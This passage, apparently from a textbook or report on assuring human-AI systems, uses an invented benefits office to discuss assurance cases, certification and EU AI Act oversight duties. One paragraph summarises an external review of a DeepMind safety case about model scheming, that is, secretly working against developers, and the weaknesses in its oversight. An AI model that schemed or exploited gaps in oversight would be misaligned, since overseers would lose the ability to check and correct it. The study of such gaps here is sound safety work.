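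Requiring approval causes delays. An agent working at 11:27 p.m., when the false tip went out, would have to wait until morning. Someone also has to decide which actions need approval, and the Philadelphia case shows how easily a list of forbidden actions can leave one out. Allowing only submissions on an approved list is safer, but it would block harmless forms until somebody added them. Southern reports that Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the risk to outsiders but makes the tests less like real use.

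Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval. A caseworker with a target for closed cases has a reason to let the agent carry on. Separating the roles requires a second person, and a small office may not have one, but removing the target costs much less.

Even the best checks will miss some wrong decisions, so people need a way to contest them. An appeal is of little use to someone who does not know there is anything to appeal. Poland's unemployed could not see how the software had scored them, and Williams learned of the match only after his arrest. Appeals work only if people are notified of the decision and the reasons for it, and if a reviewer has the time and authority to change it.

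Checking claims more carefully can take less staff time than handling the appeals it would prevent. In the hurried benefits office, three in ten of the 440 honest people who lose their payments each month win them back on appeal. If each appeal takes 90 minutes of staff time, the 132 successful appeals take 198 hours, compared with about 44 hours in the careful office. Spending ten more minutes on each of the 650 flagged claims would take about 108 hours. If that were enough to match the careful office, it would save a net 46 hours a month, though the office would also catch less fraud. But the manager may never see the saving, because a separate tribunal with its own budget often hears the appeals.

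People who need the money for rent may give up before a hearing. The office could keep paying people who appeal until it decides their cases. Of the 590 people whose payments the hurried office stops each month, 150 have committed fraud. If all 590 appealed and each received £500 while they waited, the office would pay £75,000 to the people who had committed fraud and £220,000 to people who were entitled to the money.

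An appeal also corrects only one person's case. If a claimant wins because the model misread irregular earnings, other claimants have probably lost money for the same reason without appealing, and the office would have to search its records to find them. Detroit agreed to such a search when it promised to review its cases back to 2017. A search takes staff away from current cases and may turn up more people to compensate, so an organisation has a reason not to start one unless a court requires it.

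## Building an assurance case for a human-machine system

Suppose the benefits office has test results for its model, scores on planted claims, a staffing plan and records of appeals. Its board still has to decide whether this evidence justifies using the model. An assurance case sets out the reasoning in writing so that others can look for flaws in it.

Engineers developed assurance cases to argue that dangerous systems were safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces them to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case (an assurance case about safety) before they can go into service.

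### Claims, evidence and arguments

MITRE (2022), which runs research centres for the US government, defines a claim as an assertion that someone has to prove, and an argument as an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the office claims that its caseworkers uphold no more than a quarter of the model's wrong flags. Its evidence is that they upheld 16 of 80 wrong flags that testers planted. The planted cases were fictitious, so the office also needs an argument that staff treat real cases the same way. That argument might be that the testers copied the fictitious cases closely from real ones.

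The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of general reason a warrant. If a reader questions the warrant, the office needs backing for it, such as a trial in which caseworkers could not pick out the planted claims.

The context is the set of conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, such as ten caseworkers sharing 650 flags a month. A rebuttal, which safety engineers usually call a defeater, is a reason to doubt the case. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, as a batch of badly handled real files would. Others break the link between the evidence and the claim. If caseworkers learn that every planted claim lacks a phone number, the finding that they upheld only 16 of 80 is still accurate, but it is no longer evidence about real claims.

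Large assurance cases are hard to follow as plain text. Kelly (2003) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a way to draw them as diagrams. Engineers now use it under a standard from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group.

### A case for the benefits office

The careful office might put this claim to its board:

*With ten caseworkers and about 650 flags a month, this office leaves fewer than 1% of honest claimants wrongly without a payment for more than four weeks.*

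The limit is invented, and a real board would have to defend it to claimants. An office that never stopped a payment would meet it easily, so a full case needs a second claim about how much fraud the office catches. The first claim rests on four others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it | What a model test supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags no more than 5.5% of honest claims | Its results on this office's recent claims, after investigators have established the right answers | Live data that arrives late or differs from the test data | Most of the evidence |
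| Caseworkers uphold no more than 25% of wrong flags | Planted claims; a second look at real decisions | Planted claims that are easier than real ones, or that staff recognise | Examples of wrong flags to plant |
| Payments stop only after a caseworker has read a flagged file | Software logs, staffing plans, watching staff at work | A backlog, or payments that staff stop for other reasons | The number of flags that staff must handle |
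| At least 30% of people who wrongly lose a payment get it back within four weeks | A random sample of stopped payments, which the office reopens and follows | Letters without reasons; people who give up | Nothing |

On the careful office's earlier figures for wrong flags, upheld flags and successful appeals, and if every successful appeal takes less than four weeks, the share of honest claimants left without their money is:

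0.05 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.007, or 0.7%

If the office only just met the limits in the table, the share would be 0.96%, which is under 1%. But if the office let the model wrongly flag 6% of honest claims, the share could reach 1.05%. The main claim could then be false even if every supporting claim were true. A reviewer should check the arithmetic as well as the evidence.

The claim about procedure does not appear in the formula, but the formula is valid only if that claim is true. Suppose caseworkers also stop payments to 0.5% of the honest claimants whom the model did not flag, as in the third invented office. Another 47 honest people would lose payments each month, and the share left without money after four weeks would rise to 1.03%. Measuring the model and how staff treat its flags more accurately would not reveal this, because neither measurement covers unflagged claims.

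If the board cares about a group that fares worse than average, such as people with irregular earnings, the case needs a separate claim for that group, with its own limit.

### How sure the office can be about its caseworkers

The claim about caseworkers is the hardest to support. They upheld 20% of the 80 planted wrong flags, which is below the limit of 25%, but with so few flags the true rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, the office would leave just over 1% of honest claimants without their money.

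If staff kept upholding 20% of the planted wrong flags, the office would need to plant about 220 to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 25%. At 80 every six months, this would take more than 16 months, and some of the caseworkers would have left by then. Planting them all in three months, along with enough correct flags, would add about a sixth to the caseworkers' load, which might change how carefully they read.

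Combining claims also lowers confidence. If the board is 95% confident in each of the four supporting claims, its confidence that all four are true is between 80% and 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) carry probabilities through the steps of an argument, but only after checking that its logic is sound. They see this as useful mainly for less critical systems and for weighing the doubts that remain.

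There is no data to settle some doubts. For example, the office cannot estimate how likely next year's manager is to set a target for closed cases. It can instead let approval lapse if anyone sets such a target, and restore it only after a new round of planted claims. The board then needs to believe that someone will notice the change and apply the rule. An outsider can check that more easily than a forecast of how staff will behave.

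### Changes that reopen the argument

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* warns that the authors of safety cases often leave the context and assumptions unstated. Engineers then have to guess which parts of the argument a change affects. If the benefits office has written its assumptions down, it can work through each change:

| Change | Honest claims wrongly flagged | Wrong flags upheld | Still without money after four weeks | Honest claimants affected |
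|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 70% | 0.70% |
| Three caseworkers leave and the rest hurry | 5% | 35% | 70% | 1.23% |
| Better model, staff as careful as before | 3% | 20% | 70% | 0.42% |
| Better model, staff check less | 3% | 50% | 70% | 1.05% |
| Recession doubles the share of claimants with irregular earnings | 7% | 20% | 70% | 0.98% |

After the caseworkers leave, the model's test results are still valid, so the office needs new evidence only about its staff. Switching to the better model requires new evidence about both the model and the staff. The assurance case's main claim holds unless staff uphold almost half of the wrong flags, so a fairly small set of planted test claims might be enough to check the staff.

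The recession leaves the model and the staff unchanged but affects three of the supporting claims. The model exceeds the 5.5% limit set for it. Caseworkers may find irregular earnings harder to judge, and about 40% more people would have grounds for appeal. If the extra appeals meant that only two in ten people got their money back in time, the share affected would reach 1.12%.

### Three published approaches

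An office that does not want to start from nothing could use the prototype that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed for outside assessors. They set five requirements for it:

1. It should examine both how a team built the system and what resulted.
2. It should cover every stage of the work and everyone involved, including the people affected.
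3. It should give assessors clear instructions.
4. It should recommend specific improvements.
5. It should come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype has four components. One table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, and assessors use a set of interview questions to check whether those people did it. The assessors then use a second table, the maturity matrix, to grade each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template to report the grades. The overall result is one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessors did not get enough access to judge.

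Kim and colleagues tried it on a company's document-tagging tool, interviewing four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. The company built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, did not properly consult the intended users, and never deployed it. One user of the housing tool wanted concrete information about its effects on people but could not get any.

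An assessor could have made these useful findings before either organisation spent much money. But the researchers collected no data on how well the tools performed, so they tested only half of their first requirement. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and a housing worker doubted that such people would understand the questions. The six experts they consulted mostly thought the method sound, though one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Part of the funding came from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm with an interest in a market for outside assurance.

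The maturity matrix gives all topics equal weight and uses the same questions for every system, which makes systems easier to compare. The benefits board could not use it to find out how many honest people lose their payments. The interviews could still uncover defeaters for the office's case, since caseworkers in the hurried office would probably mention the backlog.

In April 2025, CaTE, the US defence centre whose Army researchers wrote the questionnaire on soldiers' trust, published a guidebook with recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which helped to set up CaTE, says the guidebook focuses on the system's reliability and its operators. This is close to Tate's third condition of trustworthiness, which concerns correct use.

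Evidence about operators is harder to get. In 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD center to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems* reported that no established standards existed for measuring calibrated trust, and the Army's questionnaire did not provide them. A weapons team could therefore follow good advice and still have much stronger evidence about the machine than about its operator. The benefits office can collect evidence about its operators more easily because it can count how often its caseworkers accept wrong flags.

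CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a statement from a robotics research consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, criticizes existing methods more bluntly. It argues that commanders will avoid even advanced systems if they remain responsible for what the systems do but cannot trust them. It says current methods "do not rise to this challenge" and gives the example of MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Under that standard, engineers list hazards and rate each by severity and probability.

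CRUSER complains more specifically that no method links the properties people want from a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, especially when people and machines work as a team. The benefits office has the same problem. Its engineers can prove that the software never stops a payment until a caseworker clicks a button, but they cannot write a software requirement that makes the caseworker read the file. CRUSER asserts this gap without demonstrating it, in a description of a research project it hoped to continue. Even if CRUSER is right, an assurance case can include evidence from outside the software, though that evidence will not be proof.

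### The Nimrod safety case

An assurance case can also hide a danger. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence team. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

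*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of that inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, so the work became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise", in the words of the review's summary. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave recalled that the safety case had left 40% of the risks unresolved, including the fatal one. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

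Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces write short ones themselves, with a major role for front-line staff, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

His preference for home-grown cases is compatible with Kim and colleagues' preference for outside assessors if insiders write the case and outsiders look for flaws in it. Nimrod crews had both the knowledge to find faults and a strong personal interest in finding them. In a benefits office, caseworkers have the knowledge and claimants have the interest, so the office needs to involve both, perhaps reaching claimants through a charity that helps people with appeals.

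### Does arguing for safety bias the answer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People making that argument tend to look for evidence that supports it, a tendency known as confirmation bias. In a message to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids this bias because nobody can choose what to show the regulator.

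In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs aren't badly affected by it. Another reply is that a required process also rests on an argument. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the experts who write a standard in effect construct a general safety case for a class of systems, but usually don't write it down. This works when the systems are alike and the experts have long experience with them. Nobody has such experience with caseworkers using AI, so an office that followed a standard process would be relying on an argument it could not inspect.

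It is harder to show that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source for this and that North Sea data did not support it. Wilkinson had helped develop the British offshore regime, so he had a stake in the dispute. He accepted that major accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases work. A 2003 review he cites found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify hazards, partly because some had never examined their operations so systematically.

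Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. They add that money for a safety case probably comes out of other safety work. Similarly, an official at the benefits office who spends a month on diagrams for the case could have spent it reopening files.

Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator who challenges the case. Challengers need access to the evidence, time to examine it and the power to withhold approval, as well as independence. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and that was not enough.

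A recent review suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses in a safety case that its developer missed. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers' aims. The company had listed some defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, about human oversight. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the outside reviewers added that the company had not properly specified what its overseers would do, and that the AI might produce more than people could realistically check. They also argued that tests of a model cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm without evidence about the organisation running it.

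Listing defeaters openly lets a challenger see which doubts the authors considered and which they missed. The authors may still choose doubts that are easy to answer, so the benefits office could ask someone with no stake in the approval to write the first list. Each defeater should stay in the case until evidence resolves it or the board records that it accepts the remaining doubt.

The benefits office can also check its assurance case against results much more easily than an air force can, because its mistakes happen every month. If the office met the limits in its case and still caught as much fraud, a random sample of 50 stopped payments would include about 26 or fewer from honest claimants. One month's sample could not reliably distinguish the careful office, which would average about 22, from an office at the limit, but it would usually identify the hurried office, which would average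 37. The reviewer should also phone the claimants, because someone who reads only the same file may repeat the caseworker's mistake.

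## What a certificate can cover

Few claimants will ever read the benefits office's assurance case. They are more likely to see a certificate, which is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a standard. A certificate is short because it leaves out the argument, the evidence and most of the conditions, so a claimant needs to know what the independent body examined. It could be any of six things:

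| Object of the certificate | Example | What a claimant can learn from it | What the claimant still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's test results | A laboratory confirms that the model correctly passed 95% of honest claims | How often the model was right about those claims | What caseworkers do with its flags |
| A product | A regulator approves a medical device | This version met the standard when people used it as instructed | Whether this office uses it as instructed |
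| A management system | A certifier confirms that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | The organisation has procedures for managing AI and follows them | How many of its decisions are wrong |
| An auditor | A professional body registers an AI auditor | The auditor is competent | Whether the auditor has examined this office |
| An operator | A regulator licenses a pilot | This person could do the job on the day of the test | Whether they have time to do it properly today |
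| A whole operation | A regulator certifies an airline | The staff, equipment and procedures were fit for the service | What has changed since |

Air travel depends on several of these at once. Regulators certify the type of aircraft, license the pilots to fly it and certify the airline. In the benefits office, by contrast, nobody licenses caseworkers to overrule a particular model. Even a full set of certificates can leave a gap if each certifier makes assumptions about the parts the others examine. Older fields have tried to close this gap by testing people and machines together.

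### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a company with a new control room to test it with a crew at the controls, in what it calls integrated system validation. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) lists what its reviewers look for. In outline, the company should:

1. Appoint a test team that had no part in the design.
2. Choose a range of events, including equipment failures, accidents, heavy workloads and problems that no written procedure fully covers. It should not favour events that crews are likely to handle well.
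3. Build a simulator that matches the real control room, down to the noise, the lighting and any delay in the information.
4. Recruit crews who are typical of the plant's operators, and include the smallest crew that the plant would use.
5. Decide in advance which measurements will determine whether the design passes, and what the limits are.
6. Try out the test on people who will not take part in the real one.
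7. Run the events and compare the results with the limits, leaving a margin because performance in the plant may vary more than in the test.
8. Correct any failure to meet a pass/fail limit before accepting the design, and write down the test's limitations.

Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor went through such a test in 2019. Leitner and Miller (2022), in *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*, describe how their two firms ran it for the supplier. Six licensed crews each did two trials, and three different crews faced each of the four scenarios. The trials were planned to last three to six hours, and the testers added surprises such as smoke in the control room and a failure of the electronic manual. Each trial stopped three times so operators could answer questions about the state of the plant and what their colleagues were doing. Crews were allowed to make mistakes, but no serious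 mistake could go both unnoticed and uncorrected.

Finland's nuclear regulator used the results when deciding whether the plant was ready to load fuel. Leitner and Miller call the method very successful, but they are judging their own work, and their paper concentrates on the method rather than the crews' scores. They also report problems. In one scenario, a phone call was supposed to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room, but some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave at all. When operators had to name their next task, one might give a power level and another a particular valve. Both answers were correct, so the testers could not easily tell whether the crew shared an understanding of the situation.

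The small number of crews is a more general weakness. If a third of all crews would fail a scenario, three crews chosen at random would still all pass it about 30% of the time. Combining all 12 trials doesn't solve this, because success at a routine start-up is weak evidence that a crew would handle an emergency.

According to the NRC's *Integrated System Validation* (1997), an inference from a test to real operation depends on four kinds of validity: how well the test represents the system, how well it represents performance, how well it is designed, and whether the data support the statistical conclusion. The Olkiluoto test represented the system well, but its data gave weak support for statistical conclusions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports similar doubts about the field as a whole.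 Experts who met in 2015 found too little guidance on which scenarios would justify general conclusions, or on how to reach a conclusion at all.

The benefits office could plant many more claims than a nuclear plant can run simulated emergencies, so its statistics would be better. But planted claims test caseworkers only in the conditions that happen to arise that month. A nuclear-style test would also deliberately create difficult conditions, with the smallest permitted staff, a late data feed and a rush of claims after a rent rise.

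### Aviation and the Boeing 737 Max

Aviation rules also cover how well equipment suits its crew. US rule 25.1302 requires that trained pilots can do every task the equipment in a large aircraft is meant for, whether they use each piece alone or with other equipment. Pilots must have the information they need in a clear form, and the equipment must behave predictably enough for them to intervene. As far as practicable, it must help them manage the errors that designers can reasonably expect. Manufacturers can show compliance through design descriptions, analysis, and evaluations or tests with pilots, and they should examine new or complex features most closely.

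A separate process deals with equipment failures:

1. The manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and rates the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.
2. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need.
3. The manufacturer shows that the design meets these requirements.
4. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the assessment and decides whether to accept it.

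The rating often depends on what pilots will do. Boeing's 737 Max included software called MCAS, which lowered the aircraft's nose if a sensor indicated that it was pitched too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. FAA guidance allowed this assumption.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface that MCAS controls. The pilots felt the nose drop and had to pull harder on the controls. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the pilots had none of the other warnings the fault would produce. On the flights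 that crashed, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They eventually switched off the electric control of the tail. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and landed safely. The next crew fought more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes before the aircraft crashed. The NTSB concluded that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

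The aircraft type, the pilots and the airlines all had the certificates they needed. The failure lay in an assumption connecting them that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Testers of the benefits model would make a similar mistake if they showed caseworkers one wrong flag on a quiet afternoon and concluded that staff with a backlog would also notice it.

The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the test does not depend on the final ones. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proven methods for checking assumptions about pilots. Such methods were long overdue, since a 2002 study by the FAA and industry, which the NTSB cites, had found that nobody could estimate how likely human error was with a particular design.

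### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out a procedure for testing medical devices with their users in guidance published in 2016. The manufacturer should:

1. Describe who will use the device, where they will use it, and every part of it that they will see or handle.
2. Identify the critical tasks, meaning those where a mistake could cause serious harm.
3. Try early versions with small groups and improve the design.
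4. Give the final version to at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, with the training that real users would get, and watch them do the critical tasks in realistic conditions.
5. Ask participants why they made each mistake, then either change the design or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

This procedure costs much less than a nuclear validation and is good at finding confusing buttons and labels, but it can miss less common mistakes. If one user in ten would make a particular error, there is about a 21% chance that none of 15 participants will make it. The procedure also has no fixed pass mark, so the outcome depends heavily on how the manufacturer and the regulator judge the mistakes they see.

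The hardest task for a doctor using an AI tool that suggests diagnoses is noticing a wrong suggestion. A test in which every suggestion is right would not measure this. Makers of software that marks medical images have therefore also compared doctors' performance with and without it. Even this comparison may not predict performance in everyday use, since older mammogram software helped doctors in experiments but not in American clinics.

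### What certifiers can offer for AI

The UK's 2025 roadmap leaves AI products out of its scope and puts off certifying the methods that assurers use. The UK government gives several reasons for the delay. Assurers often combine methods differently for each customer, a certificate might suggest agreement on best practice that does not yet exist, and certified methods are harder to change. In cyber security, certification under an established international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

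Certificates for management systems are further along. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects on people, and audit itself. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation for this standard and twelve more in progress.

A claimant who relied on such a certificate would depend on a long chain of checks. UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the organisation's procedures, and the organisation uses those procedures to check its models and staff. The organisation also decides which of its activities the management system covers. If the certificate belongs to the model's supplier, the certifier may never have visited the benefits office.

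These certificates are still useful because they cover how an organisation handles changes rather than one version of a product, so they remain meaningful when the supplier updates its model. A conscientious auditor might well ask the hurried office why staff override so few flags. But the office could meet the standard by showing that it had identified the problem and planned a response, even if it was still stopping 440 honest claims a month.

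### The proposal to certify outcomes

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) calls for certificates to cover what AI systems do for people in real use. The Digital Trust Council published it in July 2026, and one of the paper's 17 authors belongs to the council. The council could gain influence, and perhaps income, if buyers began to demand such certificates, though the paper does not endorse a particular scheme.

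Its economic argument comes from George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they will not pay extra for good ones, so firms have little reason to spend money on quality. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including laws, standards and benchmarks. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on assurance but "none" on both impact and market signalling. They found that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

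They set five requirements for a better scheme. It should produce results that buyers can compare, evaluate systems in use, measure benefits as well as risks, be independent of the AI industry, and give buyers a signal they can easily understand. Systems would earn higher tiers as their evidence improved.

Evaluating systems in use would be a real advance because an outcome certificate could distinguish the careful office from the hurried one, while a certificate for their shared model could not. Requiring evidence of benefit would also make it possible to identify an office that protected honest claimants by never stopping a payment.

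The requirement to compare systems is harder to reconcile with this. The careful office stops 1% of honest claims and the hurried one 4.5%, so their supplier's product has no single outcome to certify. If the supplier chose which customers the certifier visited, it would choose careful ones. A certifier could pick customers at random and publish the range of results, or certify each office separately. Outcomes would still depend partly on the claimants. In the third invented office, a recession raised the rate of false accusations from 2.5% to 3.9% with no change in the model or staff. An office that feared losing its certificate might also avoid difficult cases.

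Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that outcomes are hard to measure by noting that leading AI companies already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records. The base tier would rely on this kind of evidence. But much of it concerns models, and model tests, by the paper's own account, miss what happens in use. A base-tier certificate could therefore mislead claimants who assume that someone has checked the outcomes.

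Higher certification tiers also may not reflect better results. The paper takes LEED, a rating system for green buildings, as an example to learn from. Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009) found in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* that certified buildings used on average 18–39% less energy per unit of floor area than similar conventional ones. But 28–35% of them used more, and certification level had little connection with measured energy use. An AI scheme could avoid this by awarding its upper tiers only for measured outcomes.

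Measuring outcomes costs money. Suppose reopening a stopped payment takes three hours, including a call to the claimant. A sample of 50 would take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. An office a tenth the size would need about as large a sample for the same precision, so its cost per claimant would be roughly ten times as high. Small offices could share a certifier, or accept a less precise result and say so on the certificate.

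### Certificates bought for show

A certificate solves the lemons problem only if untrustworthy firms find it harder to get than trustworthy ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) tested this for websites. It found that sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals at the time, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe checked little, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from its seal. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better.

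Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that buyers may ignore certificates, and want procurement rules, insurers and investors to take them into account. This would increase demand for certificates, but not necessarily for strict certifiers, because a supplier that needs a certificate to bid for a contract has a reason to choose the certifier most likely to grant one.

The paper also warns that the industry could capture certifiers. It recommends open methods, public-interest governance and regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. Consistent certifiers could still all be too lenient, so a regulator could reopen a random sample of cases at certified offices and withdraw accreditation from certifiers who had missed serious problems. It could also assign certifiers to offices, so that no certifier would lose business by refusing a certificate.

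Regulation might make such certificates unnecessary, and the European Union already requires conformity assessments for high-risk AI. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that laws set a minimum and are slow to arrive, and that certification can provide a signal in the meantime. They cite a law Connecticut passed in June 2026 to create a pilot scheme for independent organisations that verify AI systems. Those organisations will check systems against the state's safety and governance objectives, a narrower task than certifying real-world benefit.

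### What should trigger renewal

If certification takes six months and the supplier updates its model every three, the model will have changed twice by the time the office receives its certificate. Recertifying after every update would be expensive, and the certificate would always be out of date, so the certifier has to decide which changes matter.

The NRC reviews a new validation when a change to a plant may alter operators' tasks, make those tasks more demanding, or affect screens and procedures in ways that could harm performance. Minor changes may not need one. This criterion works well for AI because it depends on how a change affects people, not on how much code the supplier rewrote. A large update that leaves the flags almost unchanged might need only a test of the model, while moving the "stop payment" button next to the "next file" button might need a new test with caseworkers.

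Certifiers can also test a wide enough range of conditions to cover ordinary changes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) accepts that a change may need no new test if earlier testing already covers its effects. In the benefits office, ten caseworkers share 650 flags a month, or 65 each. If the certifier tested them at 80 each and they still met the limits, the certificate could cover the loss of one caseworker, which would raise the load to 72 each, but not the loss of two, which would raise it to 81.

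The FDA has a similar arrangement for planned updates to AI medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the benefits model would need to include tests with caseworkers as well as tests of the model.

Retesting helps only if the test is good. After Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard rating need not change. But the repeated test did not include the alerts that a real sensor fault would cause.

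A system can decline without any event that would trigger a retest, for example as staff get used to the model and gradually check it less. Certificates therefore also need an expiry date, and the certifier should look at results before then. Some of the nuclear experts who reviewed the 2019 proposal disliked the idea of validation continuing during operation, because it could become unclear when a system had been validated. A certificate could deal with this by stating when the certifier approved the system, under what conditions, and which results would lead the certifier to suspend approval.

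An office that has just lost two caseworkers has good reason not to report the loss. Its certificate should therefore require it to send the certifier its staffing levels, flag counts, override rates and successful appeals every month. The supplier should also have to report every update. The certifier could then suspend the certificate without waiting for the office to report a problem voluntarily.

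## Legal duties of human oversight

Certificates are usually voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim essential benefits. If the benefits office were in the EU, its fraud model would be classed as high-risk.

A provider (the organisation that supplies a system) can exempt a system from this class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only reviews an assessment a person has already made. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that staff may rely too much on a system meant only to support them, and that no authority reviews the provider's judgement before launch. The benefits model could not be exempted, because the exemption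 excludes systems that profile individuals.

### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Advice from before the amendment still circulates, such as the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which tells organisations to plan for August 2026 unless the law changes.

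Systems already on the market have longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that bought its model in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years more than one that bought it a month later. The supplier's updates might end this grace period early, so the office and the supplier would need to agree on which updates count as substantial.

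### Article 14, clause by clause

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, on human oversight. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both from the intended use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee that some customers will have a backlog, so it would struggle to blame the customer for everything that happens in the hurried office.

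Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the benefits office, each item would also depend on the employer:

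| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What the supplier can provide | What depends on the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates, including those for people with irregular earnings | Time to study them; warnings about late data |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Information about automation bias; wrong flags to practise on | Workload and targets |
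| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A screen that shows why the model flagged a claim | Training |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override that takes no longer than an approval | Managers who accept overrides |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop button | A way to handle claims without the model |

Clause (e) requires the system to stop in a safe state, so a stop button alone is not enough. If the office switched off its model, reading all 10,000 claims at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, more than a month's work for ten caseworkers. Stopping safely probably means continuing to pay everyone until the model works again.

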